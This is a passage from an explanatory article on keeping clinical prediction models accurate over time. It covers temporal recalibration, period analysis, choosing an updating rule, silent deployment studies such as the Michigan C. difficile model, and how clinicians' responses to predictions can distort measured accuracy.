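To imitate the size of a typical study, the researchers trained these models on a random tenth of the registry's patients, 4,683 people diagnosed from 1995 to 2004. Follow-up ended in December 2004, so the training data included only outcomes that had occurred by the split date. The recent window was 2002 to 2004, and the test patients were 5,504 people diagnosed in 2005. The table shows each method's overestimate of ten-year risk in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

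| Method | Death from colon cancer | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.9 (0.7 to 3.2) | 2.8 (1.5 to 4.1) |
| Temporal recalibration | 0.7 (−0.6 to 1.9) | 1.3 (0.0 to 2.6) |
| Period analysis | 0.4 (−0.9 to 1.6) | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) |

Period analysis came slightly closer on average, but it underestimated the cancer risk of patients aged 85 and over, for whom temporal recalibration did better. Only 315 of the 532 patients of that age in the full training data remained in the period analysis, since many of the others had died before the window began. A hospital should check predictions for the groups that lose the most patients when the window is narrow.

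### What can go wrong with a recent window

A narrower window uses more recent data but contains fewer events. In the 2023 study, the number of colon cancer deaths fell from 1,176 in the full data to 399 in a three-year window and 134 in a one-year window. Only 45 of those 134 deaths were among patients diagnosed during that year, and estimates of risk soon after diagnosis depend mainly on such patients. A two-year window gave better-calibrated predictions than a three-year one, but with more uncertainty. For small datasets, Booth and colleagues prefer temporal recalibration, because only the baseline depends on the window.

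That advantage depends on assuming that the predictor weights have not changed. A hospital can make a rough check by comparing the weights from the full data with those from the window. In the 2020 study most were similar, but compared with grade 1, a moderately abnormal tumour (grade 2) raised the hazard by 25% in the full data and by 9% in the window. The standard errors were about twice as large in the window, so this difference could be due to chance, and the check would detect only large changes. If the weights have changed, a new baseline is not enough. In the simulations by Elayan and colleagues, correcting only the intercept after such a change left the predictions too extreme, with a calibration slope between 0.75 and 0.81.

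The recalibration window may also be unusual. Stannard, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *The long-lasting impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on population-based cancer survival*, describe how the pandemic affected cancer records from 2020 and 2021. Hospitals paused screening and found some cancers later, treatment changed, more records lacked the tumour's stage, and some patients died of covid-19. Late diagnosis also shortens recorded survival, just as screening lengthens it. A model recalibrated to those two years could apply a temporary rise in risk to patients diagnosed in 2026. Moving the window to 2024 and 2025 would exclude deaths in 2020 and 2021, but patients whose diagnosis was delayed in 2020 would still contribute to the fourth to sixth years of the survival curve.

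### No change, recalibration or refitting

Models with a yes-or-no outcome have a similar range of updates. The smallest update changes only the intercept, which shifts all the predicted risks up or down. Logistic recalibration also changes the slope, making the predictions more or less extreme. Refitting the model re-estimates every weight. Each larger update can correct more kinds of error but needs more events.

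Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, compared these options for predicting death within five years of diagnosis. They rebuilt an existing model with 55,593 English patients diagnosed from 2004 to September 2012 and tested it on 10,907 patients diagnosed from then until the end of 2014. It predicted that 76% would survive, and 79% did. They then updated or refitted the model using the 16,525 training patients diagnosed from 2010 onward as the recent group. Every method cut the error on the later patients from 3.0 percentage points to between 0.8 and 0.9. Refitting was safe with this many recent patients, but it was almost no better than changing the intercept.

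This was a fair comparison of the methods, but no hospital could have run the updated models in September 2012, because the five-year outcomes they used were complete only in 2017. By then the models would have been applied to patients diagnosed five years after the newest training patients, and the remaining error might have been larger. Period analysis and temporal recalibration shorten this delay because they can use patients whose follow-up is incomplete.

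Refitting does badly when there are few recent patients. In the same study, the unchanged approach was accurate on average for 235 recent patients in the North East of England. A model fitted to those patients alone had a calibration slope of 0.29 after correction for overfitting. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for a model trained on earlier patients from other regions.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) varied the number of new records directly. Their score estimates whether an American school student has reported a suicide attempt in the past year; it doesn't predict a later event. They built it on a 2015 survey and applied it to four later ones. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overstated the average risk in three of the four.

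They then updated the score with samples from each new survey and tested it on other students from the same survey, repeating this 50 times for each sample size. They counted a result as well calibrated if the calibration intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The last three columns show how often each method achieved this with 1,000 new records.

| Survey | Observed risk ÷ predicted risk, unchanged score | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitting |
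|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.83 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 1.02 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 0.90 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The unchanged score already met the standard in 2021, so updating it could only add noise. Refitting on 250 records, which typically included 19 to 27 reported attempts, lowered the AUC by about 0.04 in every survey. In all 50 repetitions, changing the intercept gave a better AUC and Brier score than refitting. A newer model was not reliably better either, as a score built on the 2019 survey had a larger calibration error in 2021 than the one from 2015.

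Simple updates suited this score because its slope had stayed close to 1, but other models may need more. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023, using a monitoring system that triggered an update when calibration worsened. The system triggered two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. These updates stabilized the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. They restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model.

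### Choosing an updating rule

No single updating method works best in every setting, so a hospital has to choose for its own model. To do this, it can split its patients by diagnosis date, update the model with each candidate method using only the data known on the split date, and compare the updated models and the unchanged model on patients diagnosed after that date.

An updated model must be tested on different patients from those used to update it. If a hospital changes the intercept so that the average prediction equals the observed risk in its 2025 patients, the two will match in 2025 even if the model is inaccurate in 2026. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves more generally that an update removes the errors it fitted from the data used to fit it, so only new data can show whether the update worked.

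Once the hospital has used the test patients to choose the best-performing rule, the same patients will tend to overstate how well that rule performs. If four rules are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured AUC independently with a standard error of 0.01, the rule with the highest measured AUC will look about 0.01 better than it is, on average. The bias is smaller when all the rules are tested on the same patients, because the errors in their measured AUCs tend to be correlated, but it grows with the number of rules, window lengths and settings that the researchers try.

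Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested a rule that accepts any update that improves the validation score. Across five collections of datasets, including one of clinical tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data held back from the start. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative is to choose an update on some of the data, test it on the rest, and accept it only if the gain is clearly above a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. The method guards against gains due to chance, but if all the data come from the same years, it cannot show whether the chosen update suits later years. In the school surveys, a hasty reading of the 2017 results would have led to routine updating, which would have been unnecessary in 2021.

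A hospital therefore needs a second, later group of patients that played no part in the choice. For one-year predictions with records up to the end of 2025, the order could be:

1. Apply every candidate rule to the data as known at the end of 2021.
2. Compare the results on patients diagnosed in 2022, whose one-year outcomes are complete by the end of 2023, and choose a rule.
3. Apply the chosen rule to the data as known at the end of 2023, and test it once on patients diagnosed in 2024.
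4. Apply the same rule to all the data and deliver that model.

The final test evaluates both the updating rule and one model it produced. However, each group of patients must contain enough events, and small hospitals may have too few to both choose a rule and test it. They would do better to choose a simple rule in advance, such as re-estimating the baseline risk, and use their recent patients for a single test of it.

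For ten-year predictions, choosing a rule and then testing it on later patients takes decades. With complete follow-up, the hospital would have to choose its rule on patients diagnosed in 2004 and test it on patients diagnosed in 2015. Checking only the first few years of the predictions on newer patients is quicker but leaves the later years untested.

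## Tests in live hospital data

A split by diagnosis date approximates deployment using records that a hospital extracted and cleaned long after the events. To check the approximation, researchers can test a model on past patients, run the same model on current ones and compare the results. The comparison is easiest to interpret in a silent deployment, where clinicians don't see the predictions. The predictions then can't influence care, so any change in accuracy must come from the patients, the care, the data or chance.

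### An infection model in Michigan

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) made an early direct comparison between temporal validation and performance on live data, at a University of Michigan hospital with more than 1,000 beds. Their model estimates each day whether an inpatient will develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017, using logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no predictors. In a temporal validation on 25,341 admissions from July 2019 to June 2020, its AUC was 0.778. They then ran it on live data for 26,864 admissions from July 2020 to June 2021, without showing clinicians its predictions, and the AUC was 0.767.

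The difference of 0.011 could have come from temporal shift, meaning changes in patients and care between the two years. It could also have come from what Ötles and colleagues call infrastructure shift, a difference between the data researchers extract afterwards and the data available at the time of prediction. To separate the two, they extracted the data for the same admissions from the research database after the live year ended, and reran the model.

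| Admissions | Source of data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live system | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The effect of each shift on the AUC follows by subtraction:

temporal shift = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

infrastructure shift = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

On these figures, the passage of a year did not worsen the model's ranking of patients, and the whole loss came from the data supply. The estimates are imprecise, however. The total loss has a 95% confidence interval of −0.033 to 0.056, and neither it nor the infrastructure effect was statistically significant. With only 157 infections in the earlier year and 188 in the later one, a loss of about 0.04 from temporal shift cannot be ruled out. The interval for the infrastructure effect could have been narrower, because the two sets of data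 describe the same admissions, but Ötles and colleagues ignored this pairing and resampled the sets separately.

The comparison also measures only one extra year of temporal shift. If the model had deteriorated between 2017 and 2019, the AUC of 0.778 already reflected it. The test on later patients came within about 0.01 of the live result, which supports temporal validation.

The Brier score worsened by about 0.025, of which 0.023 came from temporal shift. Ötles and colleagues describe the calibration as fair in both years, but fewer than 1% of patients became infected, and predicting 0.7% for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's score of 0.163 is what it would get by giving every uninfected patient a risk of about 40%. Its outputs were useful for ranking patients but were far from being probabilities. The Brier score worsened over time mainly because uninfected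 patients received higher scores in the second year. At a fixed alarm threshold, the share of flagged patients who became infected fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

### Why live data differ from research data

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, describes how a live model should work. A new laboratory result or a daily schedule triggers a prediction, and the software extracts and prepares the data exactly as the researchers did when they built the model. This was hard to achieve in Michigan because the research database received data between a day and a week late. Ötles and colleagues had to build a faster data feed for patients' current medications, vital signs and locations, with a delay of up to eight hours, the length of a nursing shift.

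Some of the differences came from staff entering or changing information later. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's temperature at 2 pm and enters it at 6 pm with the earlier time. A model that runs at 4 pm doesn't have the measurement, but the research database later shows it as a 2 pm value. Removing records timestamped after 4 pm would not remove this temperature. Planned start and end dates for drugs also change as doctors revise the treatment, and the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result.

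Other differences came from the software. The two data supplies processed the same ward locations differently, so the model received different location codes for the same patient. A fault in the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some data between mid-December and February, and the model failed to run on 10 of the 356 days. The live and re-extracted risk scores had a correlation of 0.9, but for 46 admissions they differed by at least 0.5. In 41 of these admissions, the patient had been in hospital on many of the days when the model failed to run.

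Of the 8,070 predictors, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected the model's performance, Ötles and colleagues took the live data from July to December 2020 and replaced one group of predictors at a time with the re-extracted values. The AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.787 with the re-extracted medication history and to 0.774 with the re-extracted current medications. The history covered the previous 90 days and should no longer have been changing, but the live system had to assemble it from the slow research database and the fast data feed.

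A retrospective split by date reproduces none of this, because its training and test patients both come from the cleaned database. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing stable predictors. For example, Ötles and colleagues replaced drug orders, which doctors often cancel or change, with records of drugs actually given. A more general solution is to store what the database contained at each moment, so that later tests can use the same data a live model would have received. Few hospitals can do this, and Ötles and colleagues recommend live testing in the meantime.

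### An emergency-visit model in Utah

In *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction in oncology*, Coombs, Orlando and colleagues (2022) tested a model on past records and then on current patients at a cancer centre in Utah. The model estimates the chance that a patient will visit an emergency department within 60 days, so that staff can consider offering acute care at home. It flags patients whose estimated risk is at least 20%. A random forest did slightly better in early tests, but the team chose logistic regression because it was easier to explain to clinicians.

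| Result | Past records | Current patients |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit within 60 days | 10% | 7% |
| Flagged as high risk | 8% | 10% |
| Visits among those flagged | 26% | 22% |
| Visits the model had flagged | 19% | 32% |

The model seems to have caught more of the visits in live use, but the 32% has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 48%. The results from past records also count 28,433 encounters with 2,385 patients, so a patient who came every week counts many times, while the live results count each patient once. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy changes between past records and live use, though it is good evidence that a hospital can put a model into live use.

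The live test included 1,236 patients, divided into a held-out group of 633 and a "deliverable" group of 603. The published percentages match the held-out group, in which the model flagged 61 patients and about 13 of them had a visit. The name "held-out" suggests that clinicians did not receive these patients' predictions, in which case the predictions could not have affected the outcomes. Nurse practitioners judged 76% of the flagged patients whose records they reviewed to be suitable for care at home, but this does not show whether those patients would have had an emergency visit.

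Coombs and colleagues also compared encounters before and after 13 January 2020, the date from which the 60-day outcome period overlapped the start of the covid-19 emergency. In the later encounters, a smaller share of flagged patients went on to have a visit, a change that no test on records from 2019 could have predicted.

### Recent live tests

In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients at three London hospital sites would need intensive care after planned surgery. One model used 31 basic clinical predictors, and another used 38, including information from booking forms and the assessment before surgery. The researchers trained and tuned both models on operations from May 2019 to May 2023. For temporal validation, they tested the models on 5,799 later operations, up to December 2023.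 They also ran a silent deployment of both for three weeks in spring 2024.

The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.88 for the basic model and from 0.92 to 0.88 for the fuller one. The effect on bed forecasts was more striking. The table gives the typical error, in beds per day, of one-day-ahead forecasts at the largest site, including those from the hospital's existing method of counting the beds that staff had booked.

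| Forecast | Test on past records | Silent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Beds booked by staff | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| Fuller model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Basic model | 1.10 | 1.28 |

The order in live use was the reverse of the order on past records, where the bookings looked best and the basic model worst. Going by the past records, the hospital would have had no reason to adopt the basic model. Those records contained bookings and assessments that staff had completed too late for the forecast. The assessment and booking data were 85–95% complete in the past records but only 45–55% in live use. Laboratory results and details of the surgery were 90–95% complete in both.

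The silent run covered only 710 operations and 81 intensive care admissions, and had too few days to calculate confidence intervals for the forecast errors. The admission rate also fell from 16.5% to 11.4%, so the patients or their care may have changed too. Hunter and colleagues blame the incomplete data more than the passage of time, because both models had been stable over the eight months of the earlier test. Extracting the same three weeks of data again later, as in Michigan, would test that explanation. At one of the three sites, the existing bookings gave the best forecasts in both tests.

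Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, had to cut a Los Angeles hospital's model of death after surgery from 58 predictors to 32 before it could run live. They dropped some predictors because the live system had limited capacity, and the procedure code because it did not exist until after the operation. The original model had an AUC of 0.925 and the live version about 0.87. Part of the drop comes from a difference in patients, because the original test included outpatients and the live test included only inpatients. Outpatients seldom die after surgery, so including them makes it easier to rank patients correctly.

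*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London will stay for more than three days. The model was right for 88% of test patients and for 78% of the 1,052 admissions in a six-month silent deployment. The error rate nearly doubled, although the researchers call the results consistent. A different mix of short and long stays can't explain most of the decline, because the model correctly identified a smaller share of both. It identified 70% of short stays, down from 79%, and 82% of long stays, down from 91%.

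| Study | Earlier test | Live test | Earlier result | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ötles and colleagues | Later admissions | Silent, one year | AUC 0.778 | AUC 0.767 |
| Hunter and colleagues, basic model | Later operations | Silent, three weeks | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.88 |
| Hunter and colleagues, fuller model | Later operations | Silent, three weeks | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.88 |
| Rigny and colleagues | Separate test set | Silent, six months | 88% correct | 78% correct |
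| Wingert and colleagues | Test set with outpatients | Partly visible to doctors, 32 months | AUC 0.925 | AUC about 0.87 |

The models that had already been tested on later patients lost the least accuracy in live data, but there are only three of them, from two hospitals. The studies also covered different outcomes and used different measures of accuracy, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

Researchers often attribute such losses to time without separating the causes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes an AI system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025 and performed worse than in earlier tests, which the researchers attributed to changes in documentation and patients. Common standards for silent trials would help. Adelaide University's *Calls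 for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review of these trials, which found that their methods and measures varied hugely and that clear guidance was lacking.

### When clinicians act on predictions

Temporal validation and silent deployment both measure a model's accuracy while nobody is using it. Clinicians who respond to the predictions may prevent the predicted events or help cause them.

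Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into 200 with a 30% risk of death and 800 with a 5% risk, and both figures are exactly right under existing care. Doctors then start using the model and change the care they give the 200 high-risk patients.

| Response to a high predicted risk | Deaths among the 200 | Deaths among all 1,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in care | 60 | 100 | 0.72 |
| Extra treatment halves the risk | 30 | 70 | 0.62 |
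| Doctors withdraw a useful treatment and the risk rises by half | 90 | 130 | 0.78 |

Extra treatment saves 30 lives but lowers the model's AUC, because fewer of the deaths now occur in the high-risk group. A monitoring team that looked only at accuracy might switch the model off. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh called such prediction models "victims of their own success" in the title of a 2019 paper.

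The harmful case is harder to notice. Doctors who see a poor predicted outlook might decide that a demanding treatment is not worthwhile and stop offering it, even though it had been helping. Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises. The observed risk in the high-risk group is now 45%, above the predicted 30%, and this mismatch is some warning. But if the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 45%, its predictions will match the observed risk for as long as doctors withhold the treatment.

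*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen even with a single yes-or-no predictor. Its simulations produce such cases even when the treatment effect is not extreme and is the same for all patients. The paper also considers patients who received poor care in the past. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them than for similar patients who were treated well, and a doctor could treat them less because of those predictions, even though poor care caused the worse outcomes.

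An accurate prediction can also fail to help because it comes too late. If a doctor already suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, a model can use that order to predict sepsis without giving the doctor any new information. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* checked for this by counting only predictions made before certain orders. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics slightly lowered the AUC under one definition of sepsis and did not lower it under two others. When the cutoff was the first order for a lactic acid test, an earlier sign of suspicion, the AUC fell to 0.75 under one of the latter two definitions. The model's apparent ability to warn doctors early therefore depended on how the researchers defined both sepsis and suspicion.

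*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes a stricter check. Independent reviewers judge when each patient's condition changed, without seeing the model's output or the time staff recognised the problem. Researchers then compare that time with the first alert and with the first sign in the records that staff had recognised the problem. Silent deployment suits this check because it records when each prediction was actually available.

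Only an impact study can show whether patients benefit. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat medical AI like any other intervention and judge it by patient outcomes. Because randomised trials are expensive, it recommends silent trials beforehand to see how a model behaves in conditions that differ from its training. If a hospital withholds predictions for a random group of patients, it can measure the model's accuracy in that group, which the model did not affect, and its benefit by comparing that group with the other patients.

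The Los Angeles study had no randomised comparison group. From March 2022, anaesthetists could see a list of high-risk patients, and in a voluntary survey they reported taking some action in 35 of 260 cases. Deaths did not change significantly during the period. Because anaesthetists reported so few actions, the list probably had little effect on deaths or on the model's measured accuracy.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models in everyday use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds during that time.

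| Model | AUC at validation | AUC after the first six months | Calibration slope at validation | Slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

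Calibration worsened in all four models. During the first six months, the AUCs of three models fell by only 0.01, while the calibration slopes of all four fell by 0.08 to 0.13. Kopanitsa found that the slope fell most when more inputs were missing or arrived late, and that the drop had little connection with changes in patient demographics. This fits the findings from Michigan and London.

But clinicians could see these models' predictions, and successful treatment of high-risk patients would also lower the slope. The two models with the largest drops also prompted urgent action on the wards. The outcomes stayed about as common as before, which is evidence against a large preventive effect, but the study can't rule out a smaller one. A group of patients whose predictions were hidden from clinicians would have made the cause clearer.

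### Recurring local validation

If a model's accuracy depends on a hospital's data supply and on what its staff do, good results at one hospital are only limited evidence that the model will work at another. *All models are local* therefore proposes recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records, then runs it silently and adjusts it with the data collected, and repeats the test periodically for as long as the model is in use. The idea comes from the software industry, where companies routinely monitor and update models after release.

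The main example is a sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported an AUC between 0.73 and 0.83 from three health systems, using data from 2013 to 2015. Later studies elsewhere found AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since said it will adapt the new version to each hospital's patients.

*All models are local* answers the objection that a hospital without suitable data might safely adopt a model that worked on a similar population. It argues that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and working practices. This is convincing for infrastructure shift, because only a test on the hospital's own live data can reveal a broken feed. External validation is still useful, though, because a hospital choosing between ten models can't run all of them silently, and results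 from many other sites would help it choose.

A more practical objection is that most models never receive even one later test. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed 109 randomly chosen articles that introduced prediction models between 1995 and 2020. They estimated a 16% chance that a model would be tested on other patients, or on patients from another period, within ten years of publication, and a 1% chance that its effect on care would be studied. For 34 of the articles, an author answered a survey, and half of these respondents said that clinicians had used their model. Only four of these 17 models had a published external validation after development. Hospitals may run checks that they don't publish, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployed medical AI, also found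 little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

Small hospitals also have too few events. The Michigan hospital had 188 infections in a year, enough for one reasonable test. A hospital a tenth of that size would need more than five years to reach 100 infections, and by then the earliest ones would be of little use for judging current performance. Hospitals could pool their results, but that would hide the local differences that the tests are supposed to detect.

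Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests a stable model every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Ötles and colleagues found that live performance differed significantly from the previous year's in two months, March and May. At a 5% false-alarm rate, two or more such months would occur by chance in about one year in eight. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how large a change must be, and how long it must last, to justify altering the model.

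The most serious difficulty arises once doctors can see the model's predictions. In the example of the withdrawn treatment, recurring validation would show a rising AUC, and updating the model would remove the only warning sign. A hospital that repeatedly checks accuracy can therefore keep using a harmful model unless it also monitors treatment and compares outcomes with those of patients whose doctors did not see the predictions.

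### Waiting for outcomes

A hospital can repeat its checks more often when it learns the outcomes sooner. For the models that Kopanitsa followed, confirming outcomes took one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. It takes far longer for models that predict further ahead. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model in Amsterdam that runs silently every morning on the day's cardiology outpatients. It predicts unplanned admission or death within two years, so the hospital can't fully check a morning's predictions until two years later.

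A five-year cancer model may no longer be useful by the time its outcomes are known. The hospital in the earlier example has 1,000 new patients a year and a constant hazard of 0.10. If a new drug halves the hazard from January 2026, the model will predict 393 deaths within five years among the patients diagnosed that year, but only 221 will occur. The hospital will not have the complete count until the end of 2031, by which time it will have given 6,000 patients predictions that are far too high.

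The hospital can find out sooner by checking the first year of each prediction. For the patients of 2026, the model predicts 95 deaths within a year of diagnosis, but about 49 occur, which the hospital will know by the end of 2027. This check works because the drug acts from the start. If the drug prevented only relapses in the fourth and fifth years, checking the first year would not reveal the error.

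Kopanitsa recommends monitoring a model's inputs in the meantime, since a hospital can count missing and late data on the day of the prediction. In the four deployed models, these counts changed before or alongside calibration. They would have revealed the failed feed in Michigan and the half-empty assessment forms in London, but not the new cancer drug, which changes nothing that doctors record at diagnosis.
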